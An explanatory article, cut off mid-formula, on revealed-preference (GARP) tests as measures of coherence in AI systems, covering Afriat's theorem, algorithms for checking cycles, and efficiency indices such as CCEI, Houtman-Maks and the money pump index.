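# Revealed-preference consistency tests as measures of coherence in AI systems

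## What does a revealed-preference test check, and why apply one to an AI system?

A revealed-preference test checks whether a record of choices could have come from one stable set of preferences. The record lists what the chooser bought, the prices, and the budget. Economists developed the test to study consumers, and since 2023 researchers have given language models the same kind of shopping problem. The test usually checks the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which forbids certain cycles among the choices.

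One reason to run the test on AI systems is an older claim about how capable ones will behave. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short 2008 conference lecture, Omohundro (2009) argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system would end up behaving as if it maximized a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. His reason was that any other system can lose resources and get nothing in return. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never arrive anywhere better by their own standards. Omohundro said that rivals and natural selection remove only the inconsistencies that somebody is currently exploiting, whereas a system able to rewrite itself could look for all of them.

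Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes a more careful version of the claim. It concedes that perfect consistency takes too much computation for any real agent. It predicts that people will be unable to point in advance to a large inconsistency in a highly optimized system, because any inconsistency simple enough for them to foresee would also be easy enough for the system to remove. It allows for exceptions, such as inconsistencies that do the agent no harm and so are not worth fixing.

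An agent can choose as if it had a utility function without ever having thought of one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes a hypothetical hospital administrator who accepts every option that costs less than 500,000 dollars per life saved, refuses every option that costs more than 600,000, and is offered nothing in between. His decisions fit any price per life between those two figures, though he may never have had a number in mind.

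This makes the claim hard to test. If we knew the system's utility function, we could count how often it failed to choose the best available option. But nobody knows such a function for a language model, and there may not be one. A revealed-preference test avoids this problem by checking only whether any utility function would account for the system's choices.

### From purchases to preferences

An observation records one choice and the options that were available. The options are usually bundles. A bundle lists a quantity of each good, so (2, 4) means two units of the first good and four of the second. Prices form a list of the same length, and the cost of bundle $x$ at prices $p$, written $p \cdot x$, is the sum of each price times the matching quantity. The budget is what the chooser has to spend. In practice, researchers take it to be the cost of the bundle the chooser bought, so every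 bundle that costs no more than this was affordable.

A utility function $U$ rationalizes a dataset if it assigns each observed choice at least as much utility as anything else the chooser could afford at the time. In symbols, if the chooser bought $x_t$ at prices $p_t$, then $U(x_t) \ge U(y)$ for every bundle $y$ with $p_t \cdot y \le p_t \cdot x_t$.

This definition on its own doesn't rule out any dataset. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that a function which gives every bundle the same number rationalizes any dataset, because every choice is optimal for a chooser who is indifferent to everything. The test therefore needs a further assumption, usually that close to any bundle there is another that the chooser strictly prefers. This holds, for instance, whenever more of each good is an improvement.

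A utility function that rationalizes a set of choices fits those choices, but it need not describe how the chooser made them. For example, suppose a one-line program always spends half its budget on each of two goods. The function $U = x_1 \times x_2$, the product of the two quantities, rationalizes all of its purchases, although the program contains no such function and compares no bundles.

The test extracts comparisons from purchases of this kind. Bundle $x$ is directly revealed preferred to $y$ if the chooser took $x$ when $y$ was affordable, and strictly so if $y$ cost less than $x$. Chains of direct comparisons give the indirect relation. If $x$ is directly revealed preferred to $y$, and $y$ to $z$, then $x$ is indirectly revealed preferred to $z$, even if the chooser never had a direct choice between $x$ and $z$. The comparisons don't depend on the unit of money. *The Empirical Content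 of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) restates the direct relation with each set of prices divided by the budget, which leaves every comparison unchanged and means the chooser always has exactly 1 to spend.

### A violation in two purchases

A chooser can fail a revealed-preference test with only two observations, for example by buying (2, 4) when the prices are (1, 2) and later buying (4, 2) when the prices are (2, 1).

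| Prices | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) | Bundle bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 10 | 8 | (2, 4) |
| (2, 1) | 8 | 10 | (4, 2) |

Each time, the chooser spent 10 on one bundle when the other would have cost 8. So (2, 4) and (4, 2) are each strictly revealed preferred to the other.

To see why no utility function can help, follow the spare money. At the first prices the chooser could have had (4, 2) and spent the remaining 2 on two more units of the first good, for a total of (6, 2). It took (2, 4) instead, so any function that rationalizes the purchase must rate (2, 4) at least as high as (6, 2). If more is better, (6, 2) beats (4, 2), and hence (2, 4) beats (4, 2). At the second prices the same reasoning runs through (2, 6) and gives the opposite ranking. A single number for each bundle cannot satisfy both. (The argument does need the leftover money to buy something. Where goods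 come only in whole units it may not, and Dziewulski and colleagues cite a result that a true utility maximizer can then violate GARP.)

Both times, the chooser bought more of the more expensive good. Either purchase could be reasonable on its own, but together they contradict each other. The half-and-half program, with the same 10 to spend, would have bought (5, 2.5) at the first prices and (2.5, 5) at the second. Each of those bundles costs 12.5 at the other prices, which is over budget, so the two purchases reveal no preference between the bundles and can't contradict each other.

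### Samuelson, Houthakker, Afriat, Varian

Paul Samuelson started the theory in 1938 with the idea that economists might use observed choices in place of preferences, which they cannot observe. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) traces how others extended the theory. The two purchases above violate Samuelson's weak axiom (WARP), which requires that if $x$ is directly revealed preferred to a different bundle $y$, then $y$ is never directly revealed preferred to $x$.

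A rule about pairs misses longer cycles. In Omohundro's example of the three cities, no two of the preferences conflict, but all three together form a cycle. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker proposed the strong axiom (SARP), which extends the ban to chains. If $x$ is revealed preferred to a different bundle $y$, either directly or through a chain of other bundles, then $y$ must not be revealed preferred to $x$ in either way.

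Both men assumed that the economist can see a consumer's whole demand function, meaning what the consumer would buy at every possible combination of prices and income. Nobody has such complete data, so in 1967 Sydney Afriat worked with a finite list of purchases instead. He found a condition, slightly weaker than Houthakker's, that holds exactly when some well-behaved utility function rationalizes the list, and he named it cyclical consistency. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to check a list of purchases against the theory, reconstruct preferences from it and predict later purchases without assuming any particular formula for the utility function. Varian also gave the condition its current name, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), and provided a fast algorithm for checking it. GARP requires that if $x$ is revealed preferred to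 $y$, directly or through a chain, then $y$ is not directly and strictly revealed preferred to $x$.

The word "strictly" separates GARP from the strong axiom (SARP) and allows for indifference. Suppose both goods cost 1 and a chooser with 4 to spend buys (3, 1) on Monday and (1, 3) on Tuesday. Each bundle was affordable when the chooser bought the other, so the choices violate both WARP and SARP. But they make sense for a shopper who cares only about the total number of items and chooses at random between bundles with the same total. Because the two bundles cost the same, neither choice reveals a strict preference, and the record satisfies GARP.

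### What makes the test attractive for AI

Economists and AI researchers can both observe choices but not the preferences behind them. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) argues for applying the economists' method to AI systems. A GARP test needs only the model's own responses, whereas most evaluations of language models compare answers with something external, such as a correct solution, a later outcome or a human judgement. A researcher writes a set of problems with varying prices and incomes, asks the model how much of each good it would buy, and looks for cycles in the preferences its choices reveal. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu, Shan and colleagues (2023) did this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, using budget problems about risk, time, food and the division of money between people.

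Language models can also be tested more thoroughly than human subjects. People tire, so an experimenter can give them only so many budget problems. A model will answer thousands at little cost, which gives cycles more chances to show up.

Andrews most emphasizes that satisfying GARP is both necessary and sufficient for some utility function to fit the answers. A model that passes has therefore met every requirement that utility maximization places on those answers. A typical benchmark tests for only a few symptoms of irrationality, and a model that avoids those may have others.

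That guarantee covers only the answers collected, and further questions could still turn up a cycle. It also covers less than Omohundro's claim, which was about expected utility, where the value of each outcome is weighted by how probable the agent thinks it is. A plain GARP test on bundles of goods doesn't involve probabilities. Andrews treats consistent beliefs, consistent preferences and the proper combination of the two as separate things to test, so a model could pass GARP and still handle gambles incoherently. He also stresses that whichever utility function fits may be a terrible one.

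### Why the computation has to be feasible

The standard check for GARP gives an exact answer quickly enough to be practical. It runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. The number of steps grows roughly as the cube of the number of observations, so doubling the observations multiplies the work by about eight. For 100 observations, the check takes something like a million steps, which a laptop finishes almost at once.

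When a record fails the test, one can also look for the largest part of it that contains no contradiction. The obvious method is to try every possible selection of observations, but each additional observation doubles the number of selections. With 100 observations there are more than $10^{30}$, and a machine that tested a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years.

Even if the obvious method for solving a problem is slow, a faster one may exist. NP-hardness is a formal reason to doubt that one does. NP is a large class of problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check even when it is hard to find, as with a sudoku. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. A polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP, and no one has found such a method in decades of searching.

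NP-hardness describes how the difficulty of the worst cases grows, so some instances can still be solvable in practice. Demuynck and Hjertstrand give a related example, which is testing whether a consumer's preferences over one group of goods are independent of what the consumer buys outside the group. Testing this exactly is NP-hard, yet researchers have run an exact procedure on medium-sized and even large datasets.

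Whether the exact size of a violation can be computed matters more for AI systems than it did for household surveys, because the datasets can be much larger. Andrews also wants to use that size as a penalty during training, which would require a program to compute it repeatedly. If researchers can't compute the exact figure, they must use an approximation, and a difference between two models may then come from the approximation rather than the models.

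Limited computation can also make a chooser inconsistent. Arbital describes an agent that has to judge how likely a mathematical statement is to be true. The agent gives a low probability for the statement alone, but a higher one for the statement together with a helpful intermediate result, because the result helps it see how a proof might go. This is inconsistent, since two claims can never be more probable together than either is alone. More thinking would have removed the inconsistency, but thinking takes computation. Passing a GARP test doesn't necessarily require much computation, though, since the half-and-half program passes with one division per good.

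### Coherence and goals

In these tests, a set of choices is coherent if one stable preference ordering can explain all of them. Goal-directedness is a different idea, and formal definitions of it vary. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) informally defines an agent as goal-directed if it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. By this definition, a thermostat is perhaps slightly goal-directed, and a chess program that pursues a win against every defence is more so.

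Researchers disagree about whether coherence is a sign of goal-directed behaviour. Grace holds that the pressure to become coherent also pushes systems towards goal-directed behaviour, while AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* grants that coherence does not logically require it. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* disputes the premise that incoherent agents must waste resources.

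## How does the test work, and why does passing it mean that some utility function fits?

A GARP test begins with a table of costs. For every set of prices in the record, the researcher works out what each of the purchased bundles would have cost. Suppose a chooser makes three purchases when there are three goods on sale:

| Prices | Cost of A = (4, 1, 3) | Cost of B = (3, 4, 1) | Cost of C = (1, 3, 4) | Bundle bought |
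|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | 15 | 14 | 19 | A |
| (3, 1, 2) | 19 | 15 | 14 | B |
| (2, 3, 1) | 14 | 19 | 15 | C |

The chooser spent 15 every time. It bought A when B would have cost 14, B when C would have cost 14, and C when A would have cost 14. So A is strictly revealed preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function can fit all three preferences, even though no two of the purchases conflict. When the chooser bought B, for instance, A would have cost 19, so that purchase doesn't show that it prefers B to A.

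A computer finds such cycles in three steps. It first turns the costs into a table of direct comparisons, with a 1 wherever a bundle cost no more than the one the chooser bought and a 0 elsewhere. In the example, the row for A is 1 1 0, the row for B is 0 1 1, and the row for C is 1 0 1.

Next the program adds the links implied by chains, a step called taking the transitive closure. The usual method, which Stephen Warshall published in 1962, tries each observation in turn as an intermediate link. When it tries A, C's row already has a 1 for A and A's row has a 1 for B, so the program writes a 1 for B in C's row. Using B then gives A a 1 for C, and using C gives B a 1 for A. Each round uses the entries added in earlier rounds, so one round per observation is enough to find chains of any length.

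Finally, the program checks whether the record violates GARP, which forbids any chain of revealed preferences that a strict comparison closes into a loop. Here B is revealed preferred to A through C, but the chooser bought A when B was cheaper, so the record fails the test.

With $n$ observations, Warshall's method has $n$ rounds and looks at $n^2$ entries in each, which is why the standard check takes cubic time.

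### A faster check

*A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*, by Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma, describes a method that avoids computing the chains. Each observation is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another wherever the table has a 1. GARP fails exactly when some cycle of arrows contains a strict comparison. Shiozawa's *Note on goodness-of-fit measures for the revealed preference test* (2015) also gives this restatement.

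The faster method sorts the points into strongly connected components, which are the largest groups in which you can get from any point to any other by following arrows. Every arrow inside a group is part of a cycle, because there is always a route from its end back to its start. Arrows between groups have no such route, so the program can ignore them. The record violates GARP if any arrow inside a group is strict, and passes if they are all exact ties. In the example above, all three purchases form one group and all three arrows are strict, so the record violates GARP.

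An algorithm by Robert Tarjan finds the groups by following arrows from point to point until it meets a point it has already labelled, which reveals a cycle, and then working backwards. Its running time is proportional to the number of arrows, so it grows at most with the square of the number of observations. The saving hardly matters for a hundred observations, but for ten thousand it reduces the work from roughly a trillion steps to a hundred million.

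Talla Nobibon and colleagues also prove that no method can run in less than about $n \log n$ time, which grows only a little faster than $n$ itself. They convert a list of whole numbers into a list of purchases so that two purchases contradict each other exactly when two of the numbers are equal. A program that tests for GARP could therefore also detect repeated numbers, a task that already had a known lower limit on its running time. Their paper leaves open whether any method is faster than quadratic.

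### Why two goods are a special case

The three-purchase cycle needs three goods. Rose proved in 1958, as Dziewulski and colleagues report, that with only two goods, any record that violates GARP contains two purchases that conflict with each other, so checking each pair is enough.

With two goods, any cycle of three strict revealed preferences contains a pair of choices that conflict, which can be shown on a graph. Each bundle is a point, and each budget is the region on or below a downward-sloping straight line through the chosen bundle. Suppose bundles a, b and c are in order of their ratio of the second good to the first, and a is strictly revealed preferred to b, b to c, and c to a. If b is on or below the line between a and c, then b was affordable when c was chosen, because both a and c were. But b is strictly revealed preferred to c, so those two choices conflict. If b is above that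 line, then a's budget line, which starts at a and passes above b, must also pass above c. So c was affordable when a was chosen, which conflicts with c being strictly revealed preferred to a. The same argument works for a cycle in the opposite direction.

Andrews notes that the budget problems Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 had two goods each. With only two goods, the problems could not have revealed an inconsistency that shows up only across three purchases, with no two of them in conflict.

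### Afriat's theorem

Afriat's theorem is what guarantees that a finite record without a forbidden cycle has a suitable utility function. In the version that Dziewulski and colleagues give, the following four statements are equivalent, so that if any one of them is true of a record, the others are too:

1. Some locally non-satiated preference ordering rationalizes the record. (This is the technical name for the earlier assumption that something strictly better lies close to any bundle.)
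2. The record satisfies GARP.
3. There are numbers $u_t$ and positive numbers $\lambda_t$, one of each for every observation, such that for every pair of observations $s$ and $t$,

$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t \, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t).$$

4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalizes the record.

A utility function is concave if the utility of a mix of two bundles is never less than the average of their utilities, weighted in the same proportions as the mix. For example, a bundle halfway between two others must have at least the simple average of their utilities.

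Economists call the conditions in the third statement the Afriat inequalities. The number $u_t$ is the utility of the bundle bought at observation $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is the utility of an extra unit of money at that observation. The last term, $p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$, is how much more $x_s$ would have cost than the bundle the chooser bought. If $x_s$ was more expensive, it can be better than $x_t$ by at most the utility of the extra money. If it was cheaper, it must be worse by at least the utility of the money saved. The unknown numbers are never multiplied together, so another way to run the test is to search for them directly with standard linear programming software.

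The easy part is showing that a chooser who maximizes a utility function satisfies GARP. If the chooser bought $x$ when $y$ was affordable, $x$ must have at least as much utility as $y$. If $y$ cost strictly less, then by non-satiation something better than $y$ was also affordable, so $x$ must have strictly more utility. Going around a forbidden cycle from each bundle to the one it is revealed preferred to, utility never rises and must fall at least once, so it can't return to its starting value as a cycle requires.

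The harder part is producing the numbers from GARP. Several economists have shortened Afriat's argument, including Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003) in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*. The proof by Dziewulski and colleagues sorts the purchased bundles into layers. One bundle beats another if the first is revealed preferred to the second, directly or through a chain, and the reverse is not true. The top layer contains the bundles that nothing beats, the second contains those that only top-layer bundles beat, and so on.

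Every bundle in the top layer gets a utility of 0 and a $\lambda$ of 1. The proof then works downwards. All the bundles in a layer share one utility level, and the proof makes this level low enough to satisfy every inequality in which a higher bundle is $x_t$ and a lower one is $x_s$. It then gives each lower bundle a $\lambda$ large enough to satisfy the inequalities the other way round. This is always possible, because every higher bundle was too expensive when the chooser bought the lower one. (If a higher bundle had been affordable, the lower one would have been revealed preferred to it and so would not have been in a lower layer.)

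The proof uses GARP only for bundles in the same layer. These have equal utility, so their inequalities hold only if neither bundle was strictly cheaper when the chooser bought the other. If one was, then either it belongs in a lower layer, or a chain leads from it back to the other bundle and the two form a cycle, which GARP forbids.

Once the numbers exist, this formula gives the utility function:

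$$U(x) = \min_t \{\, u_t + \lambda_t \, p_t \cdot (x - x_t) \,\}.$$

Each observation contributes one linear function, which equals $u_t$ at the bundle the chooser bought and rises by $\lambda_t$ for each extra unit of money a bundle would have cost. The utility of any bundle is the smallest value that these functions give it.

If a bundle $y$ was affordable at observation $t$, the linear function for $t$ is at most $u_t$ at $y$. Since $U$ is the minimum of the linear functions, $U(y)$ is also at most $u_t$. At $x_t$, the function for $t$ equals $u_t$, and the Afriat inequalities guarantee that the others are at least $u_t$ there, so $U(x_t)$ is exactly $u_t$. The purchase was therefore at least as good as $y$. $U$ is also continuous, increasing and concave because it is the minimum of several increasing linear functions.

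The numbers take little time to compute. *Afriat's Theorem and Negative Cycles* treats the observations as points in a network and finds the numbers with a standard shortest-path algorithm. Once a check has shown that the record is consistent, the algorithm takes time proportional to the square of the number of observations.

### Building a utility function from purchases

Suppose a chooser with 10 to spend buys (6, 2) when the prices are (1, 2), and (2, 6) when the prices are (2, 1). Each bundle would have cost 14 at the other prices, so neither is revealed preferred to the other. Both go in the top layer, with a utility of 0 and a $\lambda$ of 1. The two linear functions are $x_1 + 2x_2 - 10$ and $2x_1 + x_2 - 10$. Adding 10 to both changes none of the rankings, and leaves

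$$U(x) = \min(x_1 + 2x_2,\; 2x_1 + x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + \min(x_1, x_2).$$

In other words, a bundle scores one point for each item and another for each pair containing one of each good. Both purchases score 10. A bundle's score is never more than $x_1 + 2x_2$, which is its cost at the first prices, so no bundle affordable at those prices scores more than 10. The same holds for $2x_1 + x_2$ at the second prices.

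The product $(x_1 + 2)(x_2 + 2)$ also rationalizes both purchases, but the two functions lead to different predictions. For example, at prices (1, 3) with 12 to spend, a chooser who counts items and pairs would buy 12 units of the first good and none of the second, while one who maximizes the product would buy 8 units of the first and one and a third of the second.

A third purchase can help to separate them. Suppose that when both goods cost 1, the chooser spends 7 on (6, 1). That bundle would have cost 8 at the first prices, so (6, 2) is revealed preferred to it and (6, 1) goes in the second layer. Its utility is 2 below that of the top layer, because it was 2 cheaper than (6, 2) at the first prices. At the new prices, however, each of the earlier bundles would have cost only 1 more than the chooser spent. For 1 unit of money to account for a difference of 2 in utility, $\lambda$ has to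 be 2. The utility function then becomes

$$U(x) = \min(x_1 + 2x_2,\; 2x_1 + x_2,\; 2x_1 + 2x_2 - 6).$$

It gives (6, 1) a score of 8 and still gives the first two purchases 10. The product no longer fits, because someone maximizing it would have split the 7 equally between the goods. Many other functions still fit all three purchases, and further purchases would narrow them down, but never to just one.

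People who know the theory can also pass the test on purpose. Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, in *GARP for Kids*, tested whether children choose consistently between bags of potato chips and boxes of fruit juice. For an adult comparison group, they first tried economics graduate students and faculty, who said afterwards that they had cared more about avoiding embarrassing violations than about getting the snacks they preferred. Most took only one of the two goods, because they knew this would satisfy GARP. The researchers then switched to undergraduates who had not yet studied the theory.

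### Why concavity comes free, and non-satiation does not

The fourth statement in Afriat's theorem assumes far more about the utility function than the first, yet both are true of exactly the same records. So if any locally non-satiated function fits a record, a concave one does too. Polisson and Renou, in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, call this one of the more curious features of the theorem and offer a proof meant to explain it.

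A concave utility function favours mixtures, and choices from straight budget lines can't reveal a dislike of mixtures without violating GARP. To show that dislike, a chooser would have to turn down a mixture in favour of each of its ingredients. Take (4, 0), (0, 4) and the bundle halfway between them, (2, 2). Suppose the chooser buys (4, 0) when (2, 2) costs less. The cost of (2, 2) is always halfway between the costs of the other two, so (0, 4) must be cheaper still, and (4, 0) is strictly revealed preferred to (0, 4). If the chooser also buys (0, 4) at a time when (2, 2) costs less, the same reasoning gives the opposite preference, and the two preferences together violate GARP.

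For example, a shopper whose utility is the larger of the two quantities, $\max(x_1, x_2)$, gains nothing from a mixture and, at any ordinary prices, spends everything on the cheaper good. A shopper who cares only about the total number of items has a concave utility function but does the same, so a researcher can't tell the two apart from their purchases. If a researcher fits Afriat's function to a model's answers and finds a preference for variety, that preference may come from the construction rather than the model.

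This result depends on the record being finite. According to Dziewulski and colleagues, Philip Reny showed that GARP is still necessary and sufficient for an increasing utility function to fit an infinite record. He also constructed an infinite record that satisfies GARP but that no increasing and concave function can fit.

Non-satiation is different, because without it, someone indifferent between all bundles could have made any set of purchases. But assuming it also means that a utility maximizer can fail the test. In the introductory example of a violation, the chooser bought (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (4, 2) at prices (2, 1). Both bundles contain six items. Someone who wanted six items and had no use for a seventh could sensibly have bought either bundle both times, without caring which was cheaper. Their utility function, $\min(x_1 + x_2, 6)$, rationalizes both purchases. The purchases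 violate GARP because non-satiation implies that the money saved by choosing the cheaper bundle could have bought something worthwhile.

### Budgets that are not straight lines

Many real budgets involve bulk discounts, rationing or taxes, so the cost of a bundle isn't just a sum of prices times quantities. In 2009 Françoise Forges and Enrico Minelli extended Afriat's theorem to such cases. In the restatement by Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021), a function $g_t$ describes the budget at each observation. A bundle $x$ is affordable if $g_t(x) \le 0$, and the bundle the chooser bought, $x_t$, satisfies $g_t(x_t) = 0$. The function must be continuous and locally non-satiated, and it must never fall when quantities rise. The set of affordable bundles must be closed and bounded. For an ordinary budget, $g_t(x)$ is $p_t \cdot (x - x_t)$, the term that appears in the Afriat inequalities.

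The argument then works as before, with $g_t(x)$ in place of that term. The bundle chosen in observation $t$ is strictly revealed preferred to $x$ if $g_t(x) < 0$. GARP forbids the same cycles, and the minimum formula again gives an increasing utility function.

However, this function need not be concave, and the data can now contradict concavity. Suppose the prices are (2, 1), the chooser has 8 to spend, and a ration allows at most 3 units of the second good. It buys (4, 0), although (2, 2) would have cost only 6. Later the prices are (1, 2), the ration applies to the first good instead, and it buys (0, 4), although (2, 2) would again have cost only 6. Each time, the ration ruled out the other purchase, so the two purchases don't conflict and the record satisfies GARP. But the chooser has picked each of these bundles over the one halfway between them, which no increasing concave function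 allows. The shopper who cares only about the larger quantity would have made the same choices.

If the budget functions are concave, as they can be with bulk discounts, the minimum formula gives a concave utility function, so satisfying GARP is again both necessary and sufficient for such a function to fit the choices.

### Choosing from a short list

Often a chooser picks from a handful of options rather than dividing up a budget. A utility maximizer can then violate GARP even when the options have prices. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example with two goods that come only in whole units. The chooser spends 3 each time, buying one unit of the first good at prices (3, 2) and one unit of the second at prices (2, 3). These choices violate GARP because it takes the more expensive item both times. But it could afford only one item either way, and someone who only counts items would be equally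 happy with both. Dziewulski and colleagues report a remedy by Matthew Polisson and John Quah. If the chooser also wants something divisible, even something the researcher doesn't observe, then a utility maximizer will never waste money and will satisfy GARP. An experimenter could arrange this by letting the chooser keep the change and making sure that the chooser values it.

Because many of the children struggled with the arithmetic of a budget, Harbaugh and colleagues gave each child eleven lists of three to seven bundles and asked them to circle the one they liked best on each. Bundle A counts as directly revealed preferred to bundle B if the child chose A over B, or over a bundle with at least as much of both goods as B and more of at least one.

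This requires a stronger assumption than non-satiation. Suppose a child picks (3, 2) from a list that includes (2, 4), and picks (2, 3) from a list that includes (4, 2). Since (2, 4) is (2, 3) plus one more unit of the second good, the first choice seems to favour (3, 2) over (2, 3). By the same reasoning, the second choice seems to favour (2, 3) over (3, 2). But if an extra unit might be worth nothing, the child could be indifferent between all four bundles. Non-satiation only guarantees that something better exists near each bundle, which need not be on the list. The researchers therefore assumed strong monotonicity, which means that more of any one good is always strictly better. Under this assumption, the two choices contradict each other.

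Some options, such as three job offers, are not quantities, so the test cannot assume that the chooser prefers more to less. *Testing for Rationality* (Dean 2015) considers experiments in which the researcher assumes that the chosen option is strictly better than every other option on the list. The choices then pass the test if they contain no cycle. If they pass, the researcher can construct a utility function by ranking the options the chooser picked at least once, with each above any it was chosen over, and giving every other option a lower utility than all of these. But this version of the test no longer allows for indifference. A chooser who repeatedly tosses a coin between two equally good jobs will eventually pick each over the other and fail.

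The researcher can also specify which options are clearly better than others. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a theorem by Hiroki Nishimura, Efe Ok and John Quah that uses this approach. Bundle A is strictly revealed preferred to bundle B if the chooser picked A when something clearly better than B was available. The data satisfy the resulting version of GARP exactly when some preference ordering fits the choices and agrees with the researcher about which options are clearly better.

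This can make the test stricter as well as more general. Suppose a chooser spends 2 on a ticket that pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads, when the same money would have bought a ticket that pays 2 if it lands tails. This doesn't violate ordinary GARP, because a single purchase can't form a cycle. But the tails ticket offers twice the prize at the same odds. If the researcher counts that as clearly better, the chooser fails the stricter test on this one purchase.

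## How is the severity of a failure measured?

One mistake is enough to fail a GARP test. A model that applied the same sensible rule to a thousand budget problems but misread one price could get the same result as a model that picks at random. People often fail too. *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data* (Dean and Martin, 2011) cites an experiment in which 83% of subjects violated GARP and a study in which 55% of households did.

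Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, argued that exact maximization was never a plausible hypothesis. With enough data, economists can always reject it, even for someone whose choices come very close. He thought they should ask how far the choices fall short, and whether the shortfall is large enough to matter.

Choices can violate GARP without violating it by much. *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* (Varian, 1990) looked at 38 long-term patients at Central Islip State Hospital, who earned tokens and spent them on goods such as cigarettes, candy and milk. Over seven weeks, the experimenters doubled some prices and halved others. Nine of the patients violated GARP, but to remove every violation, Varian needed to shrink the budgets for only 14 of the weekly purchases, and only five of those by more than 5%.

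### Shrinking the budgets

The most common measure of severity is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat proposed in 1973. It makes the test more lenient by ignoring small savings. Normally, the bundle a chooser buys is revealed preferred to every bundle that cost no more. At efficiency level $e$, a number between 0 and 1, this holds only for bundles that cost no more than a fraction $e$ of what the chooser spent:

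$$p_t \cdot x_s \le e \, (p_t \cdot x_t).$$

The comparison is strict if the left side is smaller. Varian describes the efficiency level $e$ as allowing a margin of error. When $e$ is 0.9, a bundle that would have cost 5% less doesn't count as worse than the one the chooser bought. As $e$ falls, fewer comparisons count, and at 0 none remain to conflict. The CCEI is the highest level at which the record satisfies GARP or, if there is no highest, the upper limit of the levels at which it does.

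In the three-purchase cycle from the previous section, the chooser spent 15 each time and could have bought the next bundle in the cycle for 14. At any efficiency level above 14/15, all three comparisons are still strict, so the cycle violates GARP. At exactly 14/15 they become ties, which GARP allows. The CCEI is therefore 14/15, or about 0.93.

A cycle disappears as soon as one of its comparisons does, so if the savings in a cycle differ, the CCEI depends on the smallest one as a share of spending. If there are several cycles, it depends on the one that is hardest to break. The CCEI therefore indicates a large error when every comparison in at least one cycle involves a large saving. Dean points out that one crazy choice can reduce the CCEI to 0, and that it doesn't change however many further violations there are, as long as none is worse than the worst one.

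Varian's alternative gives each observation its own efficiency level $e_t$ and keeps these levels as close to 1 as possible. One version minimizes the sum of squares

$$\sum_t (1 - e_t)^2$$

over all the sets of levels at which the record satisfies GARP. For the three-purchase cycle, it is enough to lower one level to just below 14/15 and leave the other two at 1, so the sum can come as close as we like to 1/225. Squaring makes one big reduction count for more than several small ones with the same total. The separate levels also show which purchases are causing the trouble.

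### Discarding purchases

The Houtman-Maks index keeps as many observations as it can and discards the rest. If the record has $n$ observations, the index is

$$\frac{1}{n} \max \{\, |S| : \text{the observations in } S \text{ satisfy GARP} \,\},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of observations in the set $S$. Discarding any one purchase breaks the three-purchase cycle, so its score is 2/3. As Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, explain, this index, Varian's and the CCEI are different ways of combining the same efficiency levels into one number. Discarding a purchase amounts to setting its level to 0.

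The Houtman-Maks index measures severity by how many purchases must be removed to make the rest consistent, regardless of how much money is involved. Dean and Martin illustrate this with two consumers who each have 10 to spend. At prices (2, 2), one buys (1, 4) and the other buys (2, 3). At prices (3, 1), both buy (3, 1). Each violates GARP and scores 1/2. But at the second prices, the first consumer could have saved 3 by buying their earlier bundle again, while the second could have saved only 1. Their CCEIs are 0.8 and 0.9, respectively.

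### Putting a price on the cycle

A chooser's purchases also suggest what they would pay to exchange one bundle for another. In the three-purchase cycle, the chooser bought A when B was 1 unit of money cheaper, so they should be willing to trade B plus 1 unit for A. By the same reasoning, they would pay 1 unit to exchange C for B, and 1 unit to exchange A for C. A trader could take them from C to B to A and back to C, and collect 3 units.

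Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, turned this into an index. For a cycle of $m$ observations $k_1, \dots, k_m$, with $k_{m+1} = k_1$, the money pump index is

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_{k_i} \cdot (x_{k_i} - x_{k_{i+1}})}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_{k_i} \cdot x_{k_i}}.$$

The money pump index is the amount the trader collects divided by the amount the chooser spent. For the three-purchase cycle, this is 3/45, or 1/15. Unlike the CCEI, the index adds up all the savings in the cycle, so one large saving is enough to make it large. When Echenique and colleagues applied it to food spending data, they found many violations, most of them small.

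A record with several cycles has several such numbers, which researchers have to summarize. Echenique and colleagues recommend the mean or the median. In *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, Kader (2026) works through a record of three purchases in which the first and second conflict, the second and third conflict, and all three form a longer cycle. The three cycles have values of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.2, with a mean of about 0.19. Without the third purchase, there would be only the first cycle, and the mean would be 0.25. A chooser can therefore lower the mean, and appear more consistent, by adding new contradictions, provided they are mild.

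The minimum cost index doesn't average over cycles. Dean and Martin (2016), in *Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations*, designed it to respond to both the number of violations and their size. Instead of removing whole purchases, it removes individual comparisons, and the price of removing one is the money the chooser would have saved by taking the other bundle. Let $R$ be a set of direct comparisons, written as pairs $(t, s)$ in which $x_t$ is revealed preferred to $x_s$. The index is

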